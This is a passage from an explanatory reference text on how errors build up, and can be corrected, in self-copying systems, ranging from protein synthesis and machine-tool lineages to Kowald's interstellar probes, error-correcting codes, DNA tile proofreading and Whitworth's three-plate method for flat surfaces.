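Neither result requires a runaway increase in errors. A constant error rate can shorten life if faulty proteins do steady damage or if the cell has to use energy to remove them. To support Orgel's feedback, an experiment would have to show that errors cause more errors and thereby raise the error rate.

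Zheng and colleagues tried to link lifespan more closely to Orgel's equation. They assumed that a is 1.5 and that a cell dies when its error rate reaches 6 per cent. Under these assumptions, a lower starting error rate lengthens life modestly. Their formula, as calculated for this report, gives a lifespan of about ten generations for a cell that starts with 5 errors per 10,000 and about seven and a half for one that starts with 15. Because many cells die of something else first, Zheng and colleagues expected the link between error rate and lifespan to appear only among the longest-lived strains.

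Researchers measured how accurately yeast cells build proteins, using a gene for firefly luciferase, an enzyme that produces light. The gene carried a mutation that made the enzyme inactive unless the cell inserted the wrong amino acid at one position, so a brighter signal meant more errors. Among 235 strains bred from the same two parents, accuracy and lifespan had no detectable correlation. Among the longest-lived 10 per cent, error rate and lifespan had a fairly strong negative correlation (−0.55).

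That result comes from about two dozen strains. The study compared strains but did not follow errors as each strain aged, so it cannot show whether a exceeds 1. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that slow growth might independently improve both accuracy and survival, although they consider Orgel's theory the most coherent explanation.

They also traced part of the effect to a single gene, *VPS70*. Replacing one parent's version with the other's reduced measured errors by about 8 per cent and lengthened life by about 9 per cent. Both effects disappeared when a drug blocked the vacuole, the compartment where yeast breaks down waste. The better version of the gene may therefore help the cell destroy faulty proteins rather than make fewer of them. Either would change the light signal in the same way, because the signal depends on how many faulty molecules remain.

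### Why normal cells do not run away

A runaway increase in errors can start only if a typical error in the machinery causes at least one more error in the next set of machinery. Most errors cannot do this. Many wrong amino acids fall at positions where they barely affect how the protein works, according to *The Phenotype of Many Independently Isolated +1 Frameshift Suppressor Mutants*, a study of how ribosomes keep their place in a message. An error that matters may stop the protein from working, and the protein then cannot reduce the accuracy of anything the cell makes later. Only errors that leave a part of the machinery active but less selective contribute much to errors in the next set.

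Cells also remove many faulty proteins. *Evolution of Robustness to Protein Mistranslation by Accelerated Protein Turnover* reports that most end up either in the proteasome, which destroys proteins, or in clumps. If a cell destroyed half its faulty builders before they could do any work and left the sound ones alone, a would fall by about half, enough to stop a runaway at a = 1.5, the value Zheng and colleagues assumed. The part of the ribosome that joins amino acids together is also made of RNA, so errors in ribosomal proteins affect it only indirectly.

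Orgel doubted that such mechanisms inside the cell would be enough, and proposed that selection among cells kept the machinery accurate. Selection can preserve a population of bacteria even if errors compound uncontrollably in some of its members. It does less to protect nerve cells and other cells that an animal seldom replaces.

Disease may strengthen the feedback. The 2021 paper *Nucleolar TFIIE plays a role in ribosomal biogenesis and performance* examined cells from patients with trichothiodystrophy, an inherited disorder. Proteins in the patients' ribosomes unfolded more easily than normal, which suggested that the ribosomes contained misfolded parts. The paper presents this as new support for Orgel's theory. But the mutation also disrupts ribosome production, which could explain the faulty parts, and one comparison cannot show whether they get worse from one generation to the next.

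In any self-building system, a builder's faults must reach the next builder at less than full strength, which means a must be below 1. It must also be low enough for the settled error rate to be tolerable. At a = 0.9, errors settle at ten times the rate a faultless builder would produce, and at a = 0.99 they settle at 100 times that rate. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about cells, where a stable error rate could still be too high for good health.

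The equation also applies to dimensions. Suppose a lathe's spindle runs off centre, and each new lathe has half its parent's error plus 2 micrometres of its own. Over the generations, the error settles at 4 micrometres. But a leadscrew cut using the parent lathe's leadscrew inherits all of its error, so a is 1, and any constant cutting error adds the same amount with each copy.

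## How many generations machines could copy machines without correction

If each new leadscrew inherits all the error of the one it was copied from, the lathes will eventually be out of tolerance. The more error each copying adds, the sooner this happens. It matters only if the line needs to run for that many generations. For example, a fault that would stop copying at the twentieth generation does no harm if the stock of machines reaches its full size in a dozen.

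### The copying principle

Engineers sometimes call machine tools mother machines because they make the parts of other machines, including new machine tools. In *The Mother Machine*, an article for Keio University, Kakinuma explains the copying principle, which holds that a machined part cannot be more precise than the machine that cut it.

A machine tool shapes a part by moving a cutter and a piece of metal past each other, so the path of the cutter determines every dimension. According to the University of Utah lecture slides *Fundamentals of Errors*, no machine tool monitors this path directly. It monitors the moving parts that carry the cutter and the work, and any deviation in their movement affects the finished piece. A bowed slide produces a bowed surface, a leadscrew with the wrong pitch puts holes in the wrong places, and a wobbling spindle cuts holes that are not round. Several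 such errors can combine in one cut. *On predicting machined part accuracy from CNC machine errors* (Koutsogiannis and Vosniakos, 2023) proposes using neural networks to predict their effect on the part.

Cutting Tool Engineering's *Quantifying machine error motions* traces many of these faults to errors in making or assembling the machine's components. In a self-copying line, an error in one machine's slide can therefore become an error in the next machine's slide. The article describes a test in which an engineer replaces the cutter with a gauge and the work with a master part, then moves the gauge over the master as if cutting it. Any change in the reading is an error the machine would have cut into the work. The machine cannot cut its own master, because the master has to be much more accurate than anything the machine can make.

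According to Kakinuma, industrial robots can typically position a tool to within about 10 micrometres, and machine tools to within less than one micrometre. Machine tools do better partly because they measure the position of the moving stage as well as the rotation of the motor. Yet the parts they cut are accurate only to a few micrometres, because cutting forces bend the machine, and heat and vibration add errors. Designers reduce these errors with stiff, ribbed frames of cast iron, which also absorbs vibration.

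The copying principle gives the direction of the loss but not its size. Suppose the first machine makes errors of 1 micrometre. If each machine is 10 per cent less accurate than its parent, errors reach 10 micrometres after about 24 generations. If each is three times less accurate, they pass 10 micrometres in the third. (Both figures are calculations for this reference.)

Factories already use machine tools to make machine tools without any obvious decline in accuracy. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Exploring mother machines* describes how Mazak builds its machines using standard models from its own range. Mazak cuts the base of each machine in a single setup, because repositioning a part between cuts loses accuracy. It also advises customers that a machine needs a suitable foundation to stay accurate. The copying principle applies to a cut made without outside help. Factories can overcome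 it by measuring each new machine against a standard and correcting it, but a line of machines that copied themselves without correction could not.

### Kowald's decaying probes

Kowald considered self-copying spacecraft that would land on an asteroid, mine it, build copies of themselves and send the copies to other stars. Such probes could spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of its age, so he wanted to explain why none seems to have reached our solar system. He proposed that small faults in cutting, welding, weighing and assembly would accumulate over generations until the probes could no longer copy themselves. This could happen even if the design files in their computers stayed perfect.

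In his model, the quality of a probe in generation n is

S(n) = q^n

and the time it needs to build the next probe is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

Here q is the share of function that survives each replication, S_d is the level of function at which replication stops, and k sets the overall speed. Kowald chose q = 0.95, so each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, and S_d = 0.1. Setting k at 425 makes the first replication take 500 years. The table gives values calculated from his formulas.

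| Generation | Function remaining | Years to build the next probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 500 |
| 5 | 77% | 630 |
| 13 | 51% | 1,030 |
| 20 | 36% | 1,640 |
| 30 | 21% | 3,710 |
| 40 | 13% | 14,900 |
| 44 | 10.5% | about 91,000 |
| 45 | just under 10% | never |

Building time doubles by the thirteenth generation, and copying stops at the forty-fifth. Kowald assumed that stars are 5 light-years apart and that each trip takes 500 years. His probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000, and they never get beyond 225 light-years. Without decay, they would reach 225 light-years in 45,000 years.

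The limit of 45 generations depends on the assumed loss of 5 per cent. By the same formula, a loss of 10 per cent would stop the line after about 22 generations, and a loss of 1 per cent after about 229 (calculated for this reference). Kowald calls this a toy model because so little is known about the detailed workings of self-copying machines. The model also omits the ageing of machines in use. Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, notes that engineers have almost no experience of machines lasting more than about 50 years, whereas Kowald's first probe would have to travel for 500 years and then build for another 500.

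A more important limitation is that a fixed loss in every generation rules out any stable level of quality. In the feedback equation for protein errors, the error rate levels off if each generation passes on only part of its error. Kowald concedes that a probe could in principle avoid the decay, as cells do, but argues that nobody would want to build such a probe.

Kowald's first reason is that distant stars are worth less to the people who pay for the probes, because they pose less of a military threat and each new system visited brings fewer discoveries than the last. Even probes that never decayed would need 40,000 years to reach a star 200 light-years away. He guesses that intelligent creatures live a few thousand years at most, so the builders would have little interest in a result that far off.

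Kowald's second reason is that a probe can copy itself faster if designers accept lower accuracy. It rejects fewer parts, uses simpler equipment and has fewer inspection points to build. Very low accuracy slows copying again, because badly made equipment works inefficiently. He concludes that copying is fastest at an accuracy too low to prevent decay, and that designers would choose an accuracy between that point and the one where decay stops.

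The argument about lifespans is the more convincing of the two. Kowald sketched the relationship between accuracy and speed without data, and the sketch does not require the fastest design to decay. Cells copy quickly at error rates they can sustain indefinitely, and if checking machine parts took as little effort as mild proofreading, skipping the checks would save little. His argument also explains the absence of alien probes only if every civilisation makes the same choice, since a single line of stable probes could spread through the galaxy.

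Chirikjian expects some decay even with error correction, and would be content with a 10- to 100-fold multiplication of equipment in space. He also sees a danger in preventing decay entirely, because machines able to copy themselves forever, and to evolve, could have unforeseen harmful effects. He suggests making structural parts on site but sending computers, lasers and some chemicals from Earth, so that the machines would stop multiplying when these supplies ran out.

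Supplying parts from outside could also reduce drift. Marinko lists precision bearings and sensors among the hardest components for a self-copying system to make, so they would likely be imported. A machine that gets its bearings and leadscrews from an outside factory does not inherit dimensional errors from its parent's bearings and leadscrews.

### Drift within a 10-micrometre tolerance

Kowald's measure of function has no units, but an engineer can measure how far a dimension drifts. Suppose a leadscrew must be accurate to within 10 micrometres in either direction, the first one is perfect, and each new one inherits its parent's whole error and adds 1 micrometre of its own. The drift figures that follow are calculations for this reference and ignore wear.

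The added error may be a constant bias or vary at random. In lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Slocum (2000) distinguishes accuracy (how close a result is to the truth) from repeatability (how close results are to one another). A lathe with good repeatability but poor accuracy adds nearly the same error to every leadscrew. At 1 micrometre per generation, this bias reaches the tolerance limit in 10 generations.

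Random errors partly cancel. If each copying adds an error with a standard deviation of 1 micrometre, the total after n generations has a standard deviation of √n micrometres. Engineers often require three standard deviations to fit within the tolerance, so that about 99.7 per cent of parts pass. The number of generations that meets this requirement is

n = (T / 3s)²

where T is now the tolerance and s is the standard deviation of the error added in each generation. With a tolerance of 10 micrometres and an s of 1, n is about 11.

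The two results are close only because of the numbers chosen. Halving a bias doubles the number of generations, but halving a random error quadruples it. The last column of the next table combines a bias and a random error, each of the size shown.

| Error added per generation | Generations with a constant bias | Generations with random error | Generations with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 micrometres | 100 | 1,111 | 74 |
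| 0.5 micrometres | 20 | 44 | 10 |
| 1 micrometre | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| 2 micrometres | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 micrometres | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A real machine would probably add both kinds of error, so the last column is the most realistic. An error of 1 micrometre is optimistic for ordinary machining, because Kakinuma's parts are accurate to a few micrometres. If each copying added 3 micrometres, parts would stay within tolerance for three generations with a constant bias and one with random error.

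The three-standard-deviation requirement is strict, and random drift that exceeds it does not end every line. Suppose a lathe whose leadscrew goes out of tolerance leaves no working copies, while the other lathes continue to be copied. Half of the possible lines of descent would still be working after about 85 generations, because later errors often cancel earlier ones. If the error were instead a constant bias of the same size, every line would fail at the eleventh copy.

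But machines have many critical dimensions. If 100 of them drifted independently, about half of the lines would have at least one dimension out of tolerance by the thirteenth generation. Adding critical parts therefore shortens the life of a line even when each part is as accurate as before.

All of these lines fail eventually because each leadscrew inherits its parent's whole error. If it inherited only half, the drift would stop growing. Halving an error reduces its variance (the square of the standard deviation) to a quarter, and each copying adds a new variance of 1. The total settles where

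variance = variance/4 + 1

which gives a variance of 4/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.15 micrometres. Three standard deviations are then about 3.5 micrometres, well inside the tolerance. A constant bias of 1 micrometre would settle at 2.

With a bias and a random error of 1 micrometre each, a line of machines could continue for only four generations if each machine passed on all of its error. Cutting new parts ten times as accurately would extend that limit to 74 generations. If each machine instead passed on no more than 80 per cent of its error, the line could continue indefinitely at the original accuracy.

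Function may decline gradually even within the tolerance. A lathe that is 9 micrometres out might still work, but it has little margin left and may produce more parts that fail inspection. Kowald's steady decline and the sudden failure in these calculations are both simplifications, and a real line of machines would probably show some of each.

### How deep a line has to be

An industrial base that grows from 1 million to 10 billion machines multiplies 10,000-fold, which takes 13.3 doublings. If every machine survives and makes one copy per doubling, the average depth at the end is about half the number of doublings, or 6.6 generations. Here and in the rest of this discussion of depth, the original million machines count as generation zero and are assumed to be equally accurate.

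Fourteen rounds of copying take the stock past 10 billion. At that point only 3 per cent of the machines are more than 10 generations from an original, so a constant bias of 1 micrometre would barely slow the growth. But 91 per cent are more than four generations from an original. If a bias and a random error of 1 micrometre together limited lines to four generations, reaching 10 billion would take 23 rounds instead of 14. A limit of three generations would raise this to 40 rounds, and a limit of one to almost 10,000.

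Kowald's probes cannot avoid long lines of descent as easily as machines on Earth can. Each 5-light-year step requires a new generation, so a probe 100 light-years from home is 20 generations deep. On Earth, the oldest machines can keep making copies alongside the newest, which lowers the average depth. If each generation lost 5 per cent of its function, then under Kowald's formula the seventh generation would need about 40 per cent longer than the first to make a copy, and the fourteenth more than twice as long. Such a loss would therefore slow the industrial expansion on Earth without stopping it.

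Far fewer generations can be enough if a few accurate machines make many copies each. If each of a million masters makes 100 copies, and each copy makes another 100, the total reaches 10 billion in two generations. A single generation would be enough for the 100-fold multiplication that Chirikjian hopes for in space.

Making whole machines this way could be very slow. If a master makes one machine per round and no machine may be more than two generations from the master, the stock takes 141 rounds to reach 10 billion. However, only the parts that carry drift from one machine to the next have to come from masters. Cutting a leadscrew is a small part of the work of building a lathe, so a master might cut dozens in the time it takes to build one lathe.

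It would be enough for each master lathe to cut up to about 65 leadscrews per round. The original million lathes could supply all the leadscrews for the first seven rounds, bringing the stock to 128 million. The 127 million new lathes, each with a first-generation leadscrew, could then supply the next seven rounds. The stock would still double every round, no leadscrew would be more than two generations from an original, and no master would need to cut more than about 130 in total. Ordinary machines could do the rest of the work, but the masters would have to stay accurate for all of those cuts.

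### Xenobots and self-printing printers

The clearest physical example of a lineage that declines over generations is the xenobot, a small cluster of living frog cells that moves around in a dish. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) made xenobots by letting stem cells from frog embryos gather into balls of about 3,000 cells. The balls grew tiny beating hairs and began to swim.

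The researchers put 12 of these balls in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could develop into new swimming balls over five days. The researchers then moved the offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells. In four of the five trials, the balls produced only one generation of offspring, and in the fifth they produced two. The offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until the last ones were too small to swim.

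Kriegman and colleagues then used a computer simulation to search for a better starting shape, and found a C whose opening could catch loose cells. When they sculpted C-shaped clusters by hand, the lines lasted up to four generations. The average was three, though fungal contamination ended one of the three trials early. The C-shaped clusters also had larger offspring than the balls, and in both groups, lines with larger first-generation offspring tended to last longer.

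But the C-shaped clusters produced round offspring, so the improvement gave the line a better start without making it stable. The cells still had a complete frog genome, yet nothing seems to have set the size of the next cluster. That size depended on how well the parents piled up cells, much as the pitch of a new leadscrew depends on the old one.

The small number of generations is not a general limit on this kind of copying. Blackiston told IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, that the decline was due to the conditions the team had chosen. However, supplying more loose cells does not seem to solve the problem, because tripling their density hardly changed the size of the balls' offspring.

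RepRap, a plastic 3D printer designed to print many of its own parts, gave a more encouraging result. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) report in *RepRap* that one machine printed the plastic parts for a second, its child, which people assembled with bought components. On 29 May 2008 the child printed a timing-belt tensioner, the first part of a grandchild. The child was within tolerance of its parent and worked just as well. Jones and colleagues consider a perfect copy physically impossible, so they define replication as making a copy that is within specified tolerances and works as well as the original.

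They conclude that RepRap does not degenerate from one generation to the next, because people can use its screws and other adjusters to make a child as accurate as its parent. One part of a later version, for example, needs a 2.5-millimetre gap between a motor shaft and a bearing. The builder puts the shank of a drill bit of the same diameter in the gap, slides the motor up against it and tightens the screws. The drill bit sets the width of the gap, so an error in the printed part has little effect.

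This accuracy comes from outside the line of copies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on measuring instruments, usually digital callipers, that RepRap cannot make. The printer also relies on bought motors, toothed belts and threaded rods to move. It makes 48 per cent of its own parts if nuts, bolts and washers are excluded, and 13 per cent if they are included.

RepRap's tolerances are also loose. The printer positions its nozzle to within 0.1 millimetres, ten times the tolerance in the drift calculations. A father and son cut wooden replacements for the printed parts, and their machine worked. RepRap's success is therefore little evidence about whether machines could copy leadscrews or precision bearings.

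Jones and colleagues estimated that the number of RepRaps and related printers grew from four at the start of 2008 to about 4,500 two and a half years later. Those roughly ten doublings would give an average depth of about five generations if every machine had made one copy per doubling. The true average was probably lower, because commercial printers and kits accounted for many of the machines. Jones and colleagues could not tell how many RepRaps had come from other RepRaps, and the only line they described in detail consisted of a parent, a child and one part of a grandchild.

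## Digital instructions and standardized building blocks

Leadscrews drift because any pitch is possible, so the next lathe copies a slightly wrong pitch as readily as a right one. Figures on a drawing can be restored because there are only ten digits, and a smudged 0 still looks more like a 0 than any other digit. Repeated photocopying may eventually make a 50 look like a 56, but a clerk who can still read the 50 can retype it and remove the blur completely. Computers also allow only certain values, and when they copy a file they reset each value to the nearest allowed one before passing it on.

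### Why small errors disappear

Suppose a memory stores a 0 as 0 volts and a 1 as 1 volt, and each copying adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 volts. If each copier passes on the exact voltage it produces, the errors build up as they do in leadscrews. After 100 copies, about 31 per cent of the values are on the wrong side of the half-volt mark. If each copier resets the voltage to 0 or 1, a value changes only when a single error exceeds half a volt, and after 100 copies only about one value in 35,000 is wrong. (These figures are calculations for this report and assume normally distributed errors.)

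Better precision also helps digital copying far more than it helps leadscrews. Halving a leadscrew's random error quadruples the number of generations it can last. Halving the voltage error reduces the chance of a wrong value per copy from about one in 3.5 million to about one in 10^23.

But resetting makes large errors permanent. If a 1 falls to 0.4 volts, the copier turns it into a perfect 0, which is indistinguishable from a 0 that was copied correctly. To find such an error, a machine needs extra information about what the file should contain.

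### Checksums and codes

A checksum is a short number calculated from a whole file. After copying the file, the machine repeats the calculation, and if the result is different it throws the copy away and makes another. The checksum does not locate the error, but an error-correcting code can. A clerk could get the same effect by adding totals to a table of dimensions:

| | First column | Second column | Total |
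|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Second row | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 80 | 60 | |

If the 50 becomes a 56, the first row and the first column each add up to six more than their stated totals, so the figure where they cross must be six too high. If one of the totals is wrong instead, only one sum fails to match, and the dimensions are correct.

In *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, the blogger sgeos (2026) traces the first systematic error-correcting codes to Richard Hamming, who ran calculations on Bell Labs' relay computers at weekends. The computers stopped whenever they detected an error, and with no operators to restart them, he could lose a whole weekend's work. The codes he published in 1950 add check bits so that any two valid messages differ in at least three places. A message with one wrong bit is therefore closer to the original than to any other valid message,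 and a computer can reset it to the nearest valid one, just as it resets a voltage.

The next table compares ways of protecting one gigabyte of design files, or 8 billion bits. The results were calculated for this report by assuming that errors are independent and that one bit in 10 billion goes wrong each time a machine passes the files on. This error rate was chosen for illustration.

| Protection | Extra storage | Chance that an error remains after one copying |
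|---|---|---|
| None | none | 55% |
| Three copies, with a majority vote on each bit | 200% | about 1 in 4 billion |
| Hamming code, with 8 check bits for every 64 bits | 12.5% | about 1 in 300 million |

Without protection, the files would have about 11 wrong bits by the fourteenth generation, which a million machines reach in growing to 10 billion. That expansion involves about 10 billion copyings. With three copies and a vote, two or three of those copyings would leave an undetected wrong bit, because two matching errors outvote the correct copy. With the Hamming code, about 30 would leave a block with two errors. The eighth check bit lets the machine detect a double error and request another copy, although it cannot repair the error. The code therefore gives better protection than the vote for a sixteenth of the extra storage.

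The machines have to make these repairs in every generation. The chance of two errors in the same block rises with the square of the error rate, so if errors built up for 14 generations before a machine corrected them, a double error would be about 196 times as likely as after a single copying. Errors can also come in bursts, as when a scratch damages many neighbouring bits on a disc. Compact discs and the Voyager spacecraft use Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a group of bits as a single symbol, so a burst counts as only a few errors.

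### Instructions from a central master

Machines could also receive their instructions from a central master instead of inheriting them from their parents. Each machine's files would then be only one copying step from the original, whatever its generation. Even without an error-correcting code, a fourteenth-generation machine would have about 0.8 wrong bits on average instead of 11, and its offspring would inherit none of them. The owners could also stop the machines from multiplying by switching off the master.

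The disadvantage is that all the machines depend on one source. An error in the master reaches every machine built afterwards, and a broken link stops construction. A probe 100 light-years away that requested a missing page would wait 200 years for it. As a compromise, machines can copy the files from their parents while the master sends only the checksum. The checksum is a few hundred bits long, so it is easy to send repeatedly, and a machine can use it to check a gigabyte of files.

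### What the checks miss

Error-checking codes cannot detect flaws in a design. If an engineer types 56 instead of 50 and then calculates the check totals, the totals will match the 56, and every machine will receive an exact copy of the mistake. These codes also cannot correct an inaccurate leadscrew.

The checker may be faulty too. It might approve bad files or "repair" good ones, and a second checker to watch the first could also fail. As sgeos explains, von Neumann showed in work published in 1956 that this regress can end. His method replaces each component with several copies that vote, and does the same with the components that count the votes. If a component fails with probability ε, each level of voting reduces the failure rate to about

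cε²

where c is a constant that depends on the arrangement. If ε is 1 per cent and c is 3, one level of voting reduces the rate to 3 in 10,000 and a second to about 3 in 10 million. If ε is more than a third, voting makes the failure rate worse.

This result depends on the components failing independently. Three checkers built from the same faulty drawing would all make the same mistake. This is a particular danger in a self-copying line, where the checkers may all descend from one parent. The Space Shuttle had four computers that voted and a fifth that ran separately written software. Redundancy can also fail when radiation alters the memory that defines a programmable chip's circuits. sgeos cites a 2005 analysis by Sterpone and Violante, who found that up to 13 per cent of radiation faults in some of these chips could get past triple voting for this reason.

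### Parts that guide one another into place

Solid objects can also have a limited set of allowed positions. A child can press one toy brick onto another without lining them up precisely, because the studs guide the brick into place.

Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, simulated a self-copying system made of four types of small machine. The machines drift and turn freely in a virtual liquid and join into strands, and the order of the types in a strand serves as its instructions. Collisions with the liquid bend the strands, but forces between the machines tend to straighten them, and a bond that stays too far out of line can break. A strand can therefore pass on its exact sequence even though it is never exactly straight. In an earlier version of the simulation, weak attractions sometimes joined the wrong machines and caused mutations. Ewaschuk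 and Turney switched these attractions off because mutations, though useful in a model of life, may be unwelcome in manufacturing.

The physicist Neil Gershenfeld and his colleagues at MIT have worked on physical machines that assemble other machines from a small set of standard blocks. Lano compares his simulated replicator with a design that Langford, Ghassaei and Gershenfeld patented in 2018. Their blocks are considerably more complex than his, and their design relies on software and external processors to control assembly. It also does not cover how the machine would sort blocks, so someone else would have to keep the wrong block from arriving.

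### Robots that copy a string

Also at MIT, Griffith, Goldwater and Jacobson built robotic blocks that copy a string of themselves from parts arriving at random, and published the work in *Nature* in 2005. *Growing Machines* (Griffith, 2004) describes how such blocks work. Each is a 50-millimetre square with a small processor, magnetic latches and a coil on each side for sending messages. The blocks float on an air table while jets of air push them around. Each block is set to green or yellow, and the order of the colours serves as the string's instructions.

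When blocks touch, they exchange messages to decide whether to stay together. Each message has seven bits of data, four fixed bits and a parity bit, which works like a one-bit checksum. A block acts on a message only after receiving it twice in a row. Griffith put a string of five blocks (green, green, yellow, yellow, green) among loose ones and let the system run until the string had made three copies.

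According to Levine's *Machines making other machines* (2005), the blocks in the version published that year also detect and remove any that have joined wrongly. Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* contrasts this system with another self-copying robot announced in 2005, which needed its parts supplied in order. Whoever supplies the parts for such a robot is responsible for much of the error control.

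Griffith's other experiments show how much time the checks take. With their batteries disconnected, the blocks latched onto anything they touched and quickly formed irregular clumps with gaps inside. A program that accepted only one block at a time, at a single growing point, built a crystal without gaps but took much longer. Making the blocks check colour as well almost exactly doubled the time, probably because about half the arriving blocks were the wrong colour.

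The experiment is too small to give a useful error rate. Three copies of a five-block string contain only 15 new blocks. Even if all 15 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 18 per cent per block (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, calculated for this report).

### Proofreading with DNA tiles

Molecular experiments use far more parts. A DNA tile is a small structure made of DNA strands, with four sticky ends that pair with matching ends on other tiles. A new tile usually needs two correct pairings to stay attached, so the tiles already in place determine which tile can attach next.

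*Algorithmic Self-Assembly of DNA Sierpinski Triangles* (2004) describes crystals grown from such tiles in a pattern of nested triangles. It reports recognisable triangles of 100 to 200 correct tiles and estimates that 1 to 10 per cent of tiles were wrong. At 1 per cent, about 37 per cent of 100-tile patches would be perfect, but at 10 per cent only about one in 38,000 would be (calculated for this report). The researchers could use only about 20 different sticky ends, because ends that are too similar pair with each other by mistake. A memory that stored 20 values between 0 and 1 volt would have the same problem, because neighbouring values could be confused.

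These errors could be inherited. If each new row of a crystal repeats the row before it, growth copies the pattern and any errors in it, and breaking the crystal creates new edges where copying can continue.

Making tiles bind less readily reduces errors, because wrong tiles have time to fall off, but it also slows growth. Winfree and Bekbolatov, in *Proofreading tile sets*, give the best growth rate for one simple class of designs as

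r ≈ βε²

where ε is the error rate and β is a constant. Reducing errors tenfold therefore slows growth a hundredfold. Their solution is to replace each tile with a small square group of tiles. If one tile in the group is wrong, the next cannot attach without another mismatch, so growth stalls and the wrong tile has a chance to fall off. A DNA polymerase gains time in much the same way when it stalls at a mismatch. In theory, the growth rate then becomes proportional to ε or better, and a tenfold reduction in errors slows growth no more than tenfold. The price is a larger structure, since groups of two by two need four times as many tiles for the same pattern.

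Experiments support the idea. *Reducing facet nucleation during algorithmic self-assembly* reports that extra proofreading tiles made assembly more resistant to errors. The Journal Club for Condensed Matter Physics (2015) describes later tests by Schulman, Wright and Winfree using building blocks that double-check each step and halt growth that has gone wrong.

### Misplaced blocks

Lano (2024), in *Self-Folding Self-Replication*, designed a copier that rejects blocks that don't fit exactly. One moving part presses a random block onto a tape of ridged blocks. A matching block lies flush with the tape, a block on its side sticks out by one unit, and a block of the wrong type sticks out by two. A second moving part sweeps away anything that sticks out, and a third advances the tape only if the block fitted.

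However, the copier cannot detect a block that is back to front. In Lano's first design for the ridges, a tape with such a block would not fit into the next copier and would jam it. He therefore shortened the ridges. The faulty tape now passes through, but the copier misreads some types of block as others, so the reversed block becomes a mutation. Lano chose mutations because he considers a jam disastrous. This makes sense for a model of how life might have evolved, but a factory owner might prefer the jam, which stops one machine for a while but keeps the error from spreading.

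Lano's earlier replicator, which assembles blocks without folding, avoids this confusion by leaving some patterns unused. Four marks on a block, each present or absent, allow 16 patterns, but Lano uses only eight, chosen so that a block facing the wrong way cannot be mistaken for another type. Reading an unused pattern therefore indicates an error, as receiving an invalid message does in Hamming's codes. But the sorter recognises most blocks in only one of their 24 orientations, so it needs about 25 attempts for each block.

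Lano expects a single wrong bit in this replicator's instructions to have little effect, because most blocks only support the few that do the work. A missing or extra bit is much more serious, because the machine reads the instructions in fixed-length groups and the error shifts the boundaries of every group that follows.

### Who makes the blocks

All of these systems start with finished blocks. Lano assumes an essentially unlimited supply of them. Griffith cut his from acrylic with a laser and fitted them with processors, magnets and batteries. He made almost 60 but could use only about 40 at a time, because the rest were being recharged, repaired or reprogrammed. His string copied the order of the blocks, but their quality depended on work done in a workshop.

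Molecular building blocks have the advantage that undamaged molecules of the same kind are identical, so they do not become slightly larger with each generation. They can still be malformed, and some proofreading tile sets cannot build even moderately large structures when malformed tiles are present.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed extending this advantage to whole machines, which would put molecules together by moving them into position mechanically. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he projected an error rate of about one in 10^15 operations. At that rate, only about one in a million devices built with a billion operations each would contain an error. At one error in 10 billion, the estimate for DNA copying with all three checks, almost a tenth would. But Drexler calculated his figure for machines that nobody has built, whereas the error rates for DNA tiles and enzymes come largely from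 experiments.

Larger blocks have to be cut or moulded, and if the system does this itself, dimensional drift returns. Studs correct a brick's position but not its size. A row of 100 bricks that are each 5 micrometres too long is 500 micrometres too long, and if the errors were random but of the same size, the row would typically be off by about 50 micrometres. If each generation of moulds is cast from the previous generation's bricks, the new moulds also inherit the full error, as happens with leadscrews.

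Checking that the bricks fit together would not reveal the drift, because bricks from the same mould all have the same error. The problem might appear only when two lines of machines exchanged parts. If one line's bricks grew by 1 micrometre per generation and the other's shrank by the same amount, the two sets would differ by 20 micrometres after ten generations.

More detailed instructions would not make up for an inaccurate cutter. Freitas and Merkle calculate that 364 bits can describe a pair of simple interlocking blocks to an accuracy of 1 per cent, using seven bits for each coordinate of their 26 corners. Doubling the number of bits would specify each coordinate to about one part in 16,000, but a cutter with a 1 per cent error would still reproduce that error in the blocks.

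Standard blocks reduce the number of tools that have to be accurate. If every machine consists of the same few kinds of block, only the moulds and cutters that make those blocks need close control, and much less accurate machines can assemble them.

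## How a new machine can be more accurate than its parent

Standard blocks reduce the number of accurate tools a factory needs, but it still has to make those few. Modern machine tools are far more accurate than the lathes of 1800 from which they descend, even though under the copying principle each new tool should be slightly worse than the machine that cut it. Toolmakers improved accuracy by comparing parts with one another, or with something outside the line of copies, and removing the errors they found.

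### Flat plates without a flat reference

A lathe's carriage slides along straight guides, and a toolmaker needs a flat surface to check them against. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box*, toolmakers originally filed and ground two iron plates until they fitted each other. But a plate that bulges also fits a plate with a matching hollow, so both can seem flat.

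The English engineer Joseph Whitworth solved this problem with a third plate. In an account that Grace's Guide reprints, he describes colouring one plate and laying another on it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped down. He accepted the plates as flat only when all three matched in every pairing.

Let a, b and c be the heights of the three plates at their centres, measured from a flat plane through their edges. Two plates touch at the centre only if their heights cancel, so three matching pairs mean that

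a + b = 0, a + c = 0 and b + c = 0

The first two equations make b and c equal, and the third then makes them both zero, so a is zero too.

Benjamin's *Iron Plates With True Flat Surfaces* describes fitting plates A and B together, then fitting C to A, and then trying C against B. Suppose A bulges by 10 micrometres. B and C will each have a hollow of 10 micrometres, so when the fitter puts them together they touch only at the edges, with a gap of 20 micrometres in the middle, twice the error in either plate. If the fitter scrapes the edges of B and C equally until the two match, both become flat, and the fitter can then fit A to either. Real scraping is less exact, so the fitter repeats the cycle, with smaller errors each time.

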